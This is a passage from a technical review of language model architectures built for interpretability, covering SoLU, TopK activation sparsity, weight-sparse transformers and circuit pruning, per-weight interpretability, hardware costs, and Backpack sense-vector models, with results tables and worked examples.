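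Performance fell when SoLU suppressed overlapping features and recovered when LayerNorm let them through, which is some evidence that neurons mix features because doing so improves performance. Elhage and colleagues called this evidence circumstantial. LayerNorm may also have helped training, as they first intended, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

An independent comparison found a difference between SoLU and GeLU models that benchmarks did not easily reveal. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a single linear layer, the only part trained. Feeding the output of early SoLU layers into a GeLU model reduced performance more than the reverse, at every layer tested in three-layer and four-layer models. This suggests that SoLU layers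 pass on less information that another model can use, although the models were tiny compared with Anthropic's.

SoLU is now mainly a research tool. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to test a method for explaining neurons automatically, because its neurons were easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon and says the method is limited because it works only on them.

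### Why stronger sparsity was not enough

SoLU makes weak activations small but not zero, so LayerNorm can scale them back up. Setting them to exactly zero would prevent this, but Anthropic researchers tried that and abandoned it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in such a model, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

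Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that either fires or does not. The text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each one determines the next token.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. The rest of the time it has to divide its probability among three tokens. The loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.
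- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training tends to produce it. Because language models train on this kind of loss, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot produce a language model whose neurons all have one meaning.

The example depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. Language has far more features than any affordable model has neurons, so the conclusion may hold in practice, but the example doesn't show how much more readable a much wider model could be.

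### Enough neurons for every feature

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had already studied networks with more neurons than features. They compressed 512 features, each present one time in 64, into 64 numbers and trained a small network to recover them. With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of single-feature neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron. In this case, greater readability did not worsen performance, because training could settle on a solution with many single-feature neurons or one with few.

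Jermyn and colleagues then found a way to steer training towards the readable solution. A neuron's bias is a constant added to its input, and neurons with one meaning tended to have negative biases, which block faint interference from other features. The team therefore started every bias at around −1. No neuron fires at that level, so the model can't learn. To fix this, they added a small decay that moved the biases back towards zero until neurons began to activate, and switched it off for the second half of training.

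The cost of this method depended on the number of neurons:

- With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was the same as with ordinary starting biases.
- With 256 to 512, it was slightly worse.
- With more than 512, which is more neurons than features, it was slightly better.

Extra neurons still require more compute. To reduce it, the team removed connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that the full network did better for the same compute. They also tried SoLU, found that it behaved very differently, and stopped without clear results. The tasks used squared error rather than the loss that language models train on, and Bricken and colleagues point out that squared error does not favor mixed neurons in the way that loss does. Language models may therefore lose performance when made readable, even though these toy networks did not.

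### Exact sparsity in language models

Two later projects kept only the largest activations in a real language model and set the rest to zero, an operation called TopK, but neither eliminated the loss in performance.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied TopK to the vector that each layer passes on, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. They left the last two layers as they were, and phased in the constraint over the first fifth of training. Each model trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text alongside an ordinary twin. The results for the wider models were:

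| Layers | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, TopK | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

As explained earlier, even a constant gap would mean a growing penalty, and this gap more than doubled. The 24-layer TopK model predicted worse than the 8-layer ordinary one. A 24-layer TopK model with twice the width (2,048 numbers per vector instead of 1,024) predicted slightly better than the ordinary 24-layer model. But doubling the width at least doubles the number of parameters, so the size multiplier is at most about a half.

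Some of the growth in the gap probably comes from the two unconstrained layers, which make up a quarter of the smallest model and a twelfth of the largest. In an 8-layer model with 1,024 numbers per vector, the ordinary version had a perplexity of 14.67. The TopK version had a perplexity of 19.40 when every layer was sparse and 16.13 when the last two were not, so leaving the last two layers unconstrained removed about two thirds of the loss gap. Neurons in those layers also respond to the widest range of tokens.

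Takahashi and colleagues' benchmark results don't support their conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance". In the largest model, accuracy on the ARC science test's easy questions fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would score about 25%. The two models scored close to each other on Winogrande and OpenBookQA, but both were near chance, so those tests could hardly have shown a difference.

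The model gained more specialized units. In the sparse layers, each unit's activity was concentrated on fewer tokens than in the ordinary model, and adding a constant to one unit could push the generated text towards a topic such as history or science. Some of that text was repetitive or incoherent.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead put TopK inside the MLP, where SoLU also acts. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only 8 neurons per layer can be active on any token. To score readability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly, then use the description to predict which of 20 new excerpts would activate it. Guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same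 width. When the team examined 20 random neurons by hand, each responded to a recognizable concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. Counting the attention and MLP weights but not the vocabulary matrices, its layers are about 5.7 times as large, which is a size multiplier of about 0.18. Better hardware could avoid some of the extra computation by skipping the output weights of inactive neurons, but not the input weights, because the model has to compute every neuron's value before it can select the top eight.

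Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic about larger models. They trained 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons divided by the size of the residual stream, and K is the number that can be active. According to the formula, keeping the same loss while cutting K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width. Mixture-of-experts models already expand their MLPs by much larger factors without a matching rise in compute, so the researchers suggest that very sparse models may not have to give up performance. That is a projection from small models trained on short children's stories written by GPT-4, which use simple vocabulary and give the neurons few abstract concepts to represent. The simplicity of the stories might also explain why so many neurons had a single meaning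 despite the argument of Bricken and colleagues.

In a further experiment with the same model, mixing appeared when neurons were scarce. The team trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. Each ordinary neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. For example, one ordinary neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

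The best available answer to SoLU's loophole is therefore to add many more neurons and accept a larger model. Some recent work suggests that single neurons may not need this much help. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and uses them to trace circuits. A short list of relevant neurons is easier to study, but each neuron on it may still have more than one meaning.

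Both TopK designs also leave parts of the model unconstrained, the last two layers in one and attention and the residual stream in the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes from the LayerNorm loophole that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features together. It gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network at once, for example by holding most of its weights at zero.

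## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrained a whole language model at once, in work released in November 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron in their models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary transformer, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). On simple tasks, the circuits in these models are about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts equally well. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of comparable capability, a much larger penalty than SoLU's.

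The pentagon network described earlier shows why a limit on nonzero weights should discourage overlap between features. Writing its five features onto two shared neurons takes nine nonzero weights, because every feature except A uses both neurons. Giving each feature its own neuron takes only five. In an ordinary transformer, neurons are scarce, so features end up sharing them. If neurons are plentiful and nonzero weights are scarce, training should favor giving each feature its own neuron.

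Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, compares weight sparsity with other kinds of sparsity in a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. In his view, its main advantage is certainty that the connections between units are sparse and that none of them are interference weights, which exist only as a by-product of overlapping features.

### Training under the limit

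The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The training text was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient for every weight, including those that are currently zero. The gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight changed.
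2. Update every weight with the AdamW optimizer.
3. In each matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same in every matrix.

A zero weight can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights, L0, falls linearly until it reaches its target halfway through training, or 80% of the way through for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual reduction, called annealing, helped substantially, but only if they also raised the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L0 as L0 fell. When one weight in a thousand is left, this scaling multiplies the learning rate by about 32.

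They also limited activations, though much less strictly. At each point where a component reads, computes or writes values, the model keeps the largest quarter and zeroes the rest. This improved the results, but stricter limits eventually gave a worse combination of loss and circuit size.

Three smaller changes support the main one:

- The models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. It divides by the typical size of the values without subtracting their mean, so a zero stays zero.
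- A dense table with one entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary adds directly to the output scores. It records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to. The table is easy to interpret because each entry has such a simple role.
- Step 3 leaves every neuron with at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons go permanently silent.

### Finding the circuit for a task

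A model with millions of nonzero weights is still too large to read as a whole, so Gao and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each task.

Their circuits include parts of attention layers. Each attention layer contains many heads that work separately. At every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current position's query by the key of each earlier position. A softmax turns these products into attention weights, which determine how much each position counts when the head adds up the values. Each number in a query, key, value or the residual stream is called a channel.

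A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit has a single neuron that reads one channel and writes to another, which makes three nodes and two edges.

Each of the 20 Python tasks asks the model to choose between two continuations. In one, the model has to work out from a variable's earlier definition whether the variable holds a set or a string. In another, it has to guess from a file's name whether the program will read it or write to it. For each task, the search, called pruning, works as follows:

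1. Attach an adjustable mask to every node. If the mask is on, the node works normally. If it is off, the node always outputs its average value over the training text, a replacement called mean ablation.
2. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the masks, with an objective that adds the loss on the task to a penalty for each node kept. An on-or-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
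3. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit's loss on the task is exactly 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At this stage, the procedure can also rescale and shift the output scores. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.
4. Repeat the search 256 times with different settings to find a small circuit.

The circuit-size score described earlier is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks. To check that the circuits matter, the team also ablated only the circuit's nodes, leaving everything else in place, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

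### A circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The model has to predict which closing quote comes next. In the two opening tokens, the quote is joined to a parenthesis, as (" or ('. The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. The token (" writes to one channel of the residual stream, and (' writes to another.
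2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for both tokens and so detects a quote of either kind. The other is positive for (" and negative for (', so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last position is a positive constant, so it attends mainly to the opening quote and copies its type forward.
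4. A positive result raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative one raises the score of the single closing quote.

The table below follows the third step for the text `print("hello world`, with invented numbers and a query of 1.

| Token | Detector (key) | Type (value) | Attention weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| (" | 6 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
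| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

The head outputs about 0.99, so the model predicts a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −1 and the output −0.99.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because 41 is so few, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

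They also tested whether the description holds on ordinary Python code. The channel the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but they chose this example because it was unusually clean. The query is only approximately constant. Fixing it at one value over all the training text raised the loss by about a fifth as much as removing it.

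### A circuit that predicted its own failures

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An opening bracket activates a detector, and an attention head in the third layer averages the detector's activation over the text so far. A later head applies a threshold to this average. If the average is above it, the list must be nested, and the model closes two brackets.

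Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list averages 0.05 and a nested one 0.10, so the model gets both right. But after 40 tokens the nested list also averages 0.05, so the model treats it as flat. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model treat the list as nested.

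Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions on the full, unpruned model. Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long nested lists. The string circuit is less affected by this problem because only the sign of its output matters. In the invented example, 200 other tokens would reduce the attention weight on the quote to about 0.67, but the output would still be positive.

The circuit itself has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The team left another 59 neurons and attention channels out of the description, and these add 1,217 more edges. The team also merged some components that seemed to duplicate each other. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, uses seven attention channels with 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues think either of these two circuits would be hard to trace without task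 data, and they had picked all three circuits because they seemed simple.

### Capability against circuit size

The 16-fold difference comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on Python code. It held at every level of task loss that the team tried. Different changes to a sparse model had different effects:

| Change | Loss on Python code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
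| More total weights, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is the most encouraging. Adding zero weights gives training more positions to choose from and leaves each neuron with fewer connections. The increase in choice can be measured by the bits needed to record where a million nonzero weights sit, which is about 8 per weight with 100 million positions and about 11 with a billion.

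This improvement has limits. Gao and colleagues report that they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as unsolved. In the circuits for harder tasks, several nodes often represent the same concept together and also have other functions. The team suggests that a little overlap among small groups of nodes may be useful, or that their models may still be too narrow.

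Another measure of readability did not improve with sparsity. The team replaced each node in a circuit with a switch that could take only two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. If the circuit still works, a person needs to explain only when a node is on, not how strongly. More total weights tended to improve performance on this test, as with circuit size. Fewer nonzero weights generally worsened it, though the results were noisy.

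### Whether the circuits describe the model

A small circuit that solves a task might not be what the full model uses to solve it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. Drori first replicated the main result. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

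Drori then found four signs that pruning can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use:

- Pruning could solve a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of predicting "she" or "he".
- One circuit for the sensible task attended equally to every word. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name.
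- Some nodes changed roles. One was negative for female names in the pruned model and positive for male names in the full one.
- Many circuits learned the wrong rule. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so "the opposite of the second name" worked equally well. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where the genders matched, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs got almost all of these wrong.

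Normalization also makes circuits look smaller than they are. Suppose a hundred nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer, in a residual stream with an overall size of 20. The final LayerNorm divides by that size, so the answer receives 10/20, or 0.5. A circuit with only five of these nodes adds 0.5 in total, but if pruning has also shrunk the stream to a size of 1, the answer still receives 0.5. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. RMSNorm, which Gao and colleagues use, also divides by the size of the stream, so their circuits could look too small for the same reason.

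Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. Some of the problems may also come from replacing pruned nodes with zero rather than their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

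Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, a strict test of faithfulness. Under this test, for example, replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other text should make no difference. The bracket circuit has better support than most because they used it to predict errors that the full model then made.

Zhang (2026) also questions edge counts in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits then contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. When Zhang counted nodes instead, limited the normalization effect, and compared circuits that matched their models equally well, the circuits were slightly larger than before pruning. Drori also counted nodes but still found smaller circuits in most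 weight-sparse language models, which suggests that training with sparse weights does more to shrink circuits than removing weights afterwards. But Drori did not repeat that comparison with the divisor fixed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning explains a model only on the chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked whether a person could say when a single weight matters across all the training text. They tested Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse model and a dense one that Drori had trained with the same architecture, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. Their procedure for each weight was:

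1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most.
2. Give a language model the surrounding text and ask for up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters.
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where a function is true, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. This is the function's recovery.
4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function is false. Little performance should return.
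5. Count the weight as interpretable if the best function recovers at least 75% in step 3 and at most 25% in step 4. Reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions.

For example, one weight in the code model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring it only at those tokens recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

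The function might still describe quirks of the text the language model used to write it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested it on new text, first once and then on ten separate samples. The robust rate counts only weights whose average score on the ten samples was reliably high enough.

| Model | Interpretable in one test on new text | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
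| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures cover only nonzero weights. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the easier test. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the stricter test, sparsity increased the share of interpretable weights about sixfold.

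In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on loss were robustly interpretable. The method also showed detail that is not visible in a neuron's overall activity. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have different roles, such as detecting one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have a clear role that a short function can't express, because nearly all the functions depended only on a token and its immediate neighbors. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which of four language models wrote the functions, although the order of the tested transformers stayed the same. A function that passes explains when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

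### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models that predict equally well, but they do not report how this multiplier changes with model size. Much of the extra compute goes to arithmetic on zeros. On ordinary hardware, a sparse model with a billion weights takes as much compute as a dense model with a billion, even if only a million of its weights are nonzero. If both train on the same amount of text, a multiplier of 1,000 means that the sparse model predicts only as well as a dense model with a million weights, and a multiplier of 100 means that it matches a dense model with 10 million.

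Skipping the zeros is hard on a GPU. Most of a modern GPU's arithmetic capacity is in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its Tensor Cores, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. With one weight in a thousand nonzero, a block of the maximum size contains about 33 useful numbers out of 32,768. The nonzero weights can be anywhere, an arrangement called unstructured sparsity, so the chip can't gather them into solid blocks.

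Gao and colleagues tried two ways around this. The slower general-purpose cores can handle scattered weights, but they beat the Tensor Cores only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. At that break-even point, each nonzero weight takes about as long to process as 100 weights in a dense matrix. Newer Tensor Cores can also skip zeros if at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the gain was usually smaller.

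In the end, the team used neither method in training, because several parts of the training procedure would still have been dense:

- Gradients are dense. Of the six or so flops that training takes per weight and token, two are for the weight gradients. The procedure needs a gradient for every zero weight to decide which ones should come back, so skipping zeros everywhere else would save at most a factor of three. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this choice or spreading it over many steps.
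- AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of them noticeably hurt training. Other optimizers need less memory, but the team had not shown that they work as well here.
- Annealing keeps the model partly dense for much of training. If L0 falls linearly over the first half, the average density over the whole run is about 25%, so even hardware that skipped zeros for free would save only a factor of four. The team also got similar final losses with schedules that fall quickly in the first few steps.
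- Many neurons never activate, which wastes compute. The team hopes that better ways of restarting dead neurons will fix this.
- Finding the largest weights and activations takes a significant amount of time, because standard software sorts the whole list. Searching for a cutoff value instead was much faster.

Gao and colleagues believe the problems with gradients, optimizers and annealing can be solved. Drori's code already trains about three times faster than OpenAI's released code, and its exponential schedule also slightly improves the loss. With a target of one nonzero weight in 500, this schedule would reduce the average density to about 8%.

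They conclude that hardware will always make matrix multiplication slower for sparse models than for dense ones. A chip for dense matrices can move numbers in bulk along fixed paths. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that could hold more of those units. At the break-even point they measured, each nonzero weight would have to contribute about 100 times more to prediction than a dense one does to make up for the slower multiplication.

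Better software could still reduce the gap. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents new GPU code that speeds up training and use of sparse models, and notes that standard sparse routines can run slower than dense ones despite doing much less arithmetic. Part of the speedup comes from some pieces of text needing less computation than others. Weight-sparse models have the same zero weights for every text, so that part may not carry over to them.

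### Cheaper routes to sparse connections

Leo Gao describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside that the team accepted because the resulting circuits were so clean. Several later projects try to get sparse connections without pretraining a new model. OpenAI's attempt trains a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between them.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a researcher can trace or remove it separately. The method chooses A and B to minimize the average error on the model's actual activations h:

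average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

The error counts only inputs that the model produces, so the few nonzero entries go where they matter most. Yan and colleagues compared this method with other ways of replacing part of a model, including transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate an MLP. At the same loss, their method used less than 1% as much data and found circuits with fewer edges. The largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one of its matrices. They replaced every attention and MLP matrix only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and had to adjust the remaining values with further training. The decomposed model is an approximation, so researchers still have to check that it behaves like the original.

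*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an ordinarily pretrained model further to make its attention patterns sparser, after which fewer components take part in each behavior. It leaves open whether adding the sparsity from the start would give simpler circuits.

The TopK model of Korznikov and colleagues is trained from scratch, but it limits how many neurons are active and leaves their connections dense. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". In 15 other examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, whereas those of Gao and colleagues have to work across a whole task. Korznikov and colleagues also found their circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's concerns may apply to these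 circuits too.

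## Models that build each prediction from word senses: Backpacks

Weight sparsity constrains every matrix in the network, while a Backpack constrains only the path to the output. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed set of sense vectors and computed each prediction from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. A person can read off exactly how much each vector contributed. The largest Backpack in the paper needed 170 million parameters, about 37% more than the 124-million-parameter transformer whose loss it matched. An ordinary transformer still computes the weights, and that computation is no easier to read than before.

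### From senses to a prediction

The model makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A small feed-forward network turns each token into 16 sense vectors. It processes one token at a time, so "bank" has the same 16 vectors in every text.
2. An ordinary transformer processes the text so far and produces the context weights. For each of the 16 senses, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens, using the same softmax as an attention head.
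3. The model multiplies every sense vector by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The language-model head works on this sum instead of the residual stream.

The sum in step 3 is:

o = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α(ℓ, j) · C(x_j, ℓ)

Here x_j is the token at position j, C(x_j, ℓ) is its sense vector number ℓ, and α(ℓ, j) is the context weight. The head scores a candidate next token w by multiplying o by a vector E(w). Nothing nonlinear happens between the sum and the score, so the score splits into one term per sense:

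score(w) = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α(ℓ, j) · [E(w) · C(x_j, ℓ)]

The part in square brackets depends only on the word, the sense and the candidate token. The rest of the text affects only the weight in front of the brackets. An ordinary transformer can't be split this way, because each word's information passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the head.

Suppose that a model has two senses per word and the text so far is "river bank". With invented numbers, the scores for two candidate tokens might be:

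| Sense | Weight | Score for "water" | Score for "loan" | Contribution to "water" | Contribution to "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river, sense 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −2 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| river, sense 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| bank, sense 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| bank, sense 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 3.8 | −0.5 |

The gap of 4.3 makes "water" about 74 times as probable as "loan". Deleting the second sense of "bank", the financial one, would widen the gap by exactly 0.6 and make "water" about 134 times as probable. If the text were "savings bank", the transformer might give that sense a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The sense's score for "loan" would still be 5, but its contribution to "loan" would rise to 4.5.

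To interpret a sense, a researcher lists the tokens it scores highest. Hewitt and colleagues found that one sense of "science" favors "fiction" and "denial", another "settled", and another "experiments", so the senses are not dictionary meanings. The same sense number often has a similar role for different words, perhaps because one network produces all the vectors. Sense 3 favors likely next tokens, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest". Sense 14 of "build" favors things people build, such as bridges and walls. These lists are incomplete, since each sense also scores every other token in the vocabulary.

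### The cost in parameters

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on 52 billion tokens of web text. For each one, they also trained an ordinary transformer with the same design as the Backpack's weighting network. The last column gives the estimated size multiplier, interpolated linearly between neighboring transformers on the logarithm of size. The estimate treats the last pair as a tie.

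| Transformer | Backpack | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Backpack | Size multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 40M | 34.4 | 31.5 | 0.93 |
| 70M | 100M | 24.5 | 23.5 | 0.79 |
| 124M | 170M | 20.2 | 20.1 | 0.73 |

The penalty grew over this range. At the smallest size, the extra parameters improved prediction almost as much as a larger transformer would have, but at the largest they barely improved it. The estimates are rough because the published sizes are rounded, and the straight line makes the first two multipliers slightly too high.

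The largest Backpack scored higher than its smaller transformer counterpart on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word (37.5% against 34.9%). But on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the transformers led by 2.2, 4.2 and 5.6 points as size increased, even though they had fewer parameters. The Backpacks also took longer to converge in training and about 1.4 times as long to run as the transformers inside them.

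Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, made the comparison at equal parameter counts:

| Size | Training text | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Backpack | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Wikipedia | 21.09 | 24.60 | 0.15 |
| 350M | Web pages | 18.02 | 20.48 | 0.13 |

The loss gap is slightly smaller at the larger size, but the two rows use different text, and a smaller gap alone doesn't mean a smaller penalty.

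These results suggest a larger penalty than the original paper did, in which Hewitt and colleagues found that a Backpack at least matched the transformer inside it. Here, a 70-million-parameter Backpack predicted worse than a 51-million-parameter transformer with as many layers as its weighting network, which puts the size multiplier below 0.73. Training length may explain part of the difference, because Backpacks converge slowly and Skianis and colleagues trained their 70-million-parameter models on about 1.3 billion tokens.

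### Where the cost comes from

The weighted sum seems to hurt performance only slightly. When Skianis and colleagues inserted an MLP between the sum and the head, perplexity improved from 24.60 to 23.97. The change removed the main benefit of the sum, because the senses' contributions no longer added up to the model's scores. The gap between the two was about two thirds of the scores' size.

Most of the Backpack's shortfall comes from using parameters to produce sense vectors instead of adding layers. In the 70-million-parameter comparison, the transformer had 14 layers and the Backpack's weighting network had 8. Cutting the transformer to 8 layers worsened its perplexity from 21.09 to 23.38, an increase equal to about two thirds of the Backpack's shortfall.

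With 16 senses, the sense network has about as many parameters as six transformer layers of the same width, however deep the model is. At 350 million parameters, the Backpack had 18 layers and the transformer 24. A much deeper model would lose a smaller share of its layers, so this part of the penalty could shrink with scale if 16 senses remain enough. In a test with the 70-million-parameter weighting network and a shorter training run, Hewitt and colleagues measured perplexities of about 38.5 with one sense, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24 with 64.

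Part of the cost also comes from a restriction on the weights. A softmax never gives a negative weight, so the context can ignore a sense but can't count it as evidence against a word. Skianis and colleagues replaced the single softmax with a difference of two:

weights = softmax₁ − λ · softmax₂

Here λ is a number the model learns for each sense. In their example, a financial context moved the weight on the river sense of "bank" from −0.10 to −0.50. In the original design, that weight stayed at about 0.07 in both contexts. The score is still a sum of separate contributions, but some are now negative.

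The change lowered perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52 at 70 million parameters, closing 31% of the gap to the transformer. At 350 million, it closed 21%. It also slowed training by 12–16%. A further test gave little support for the idea, suggested by the "bank" example, that subtraction helps the model choose between meanings. Removing the subtraction from the trained model raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but the damage was no greater after words with many meanings than after words with one.

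### What the senses made possible

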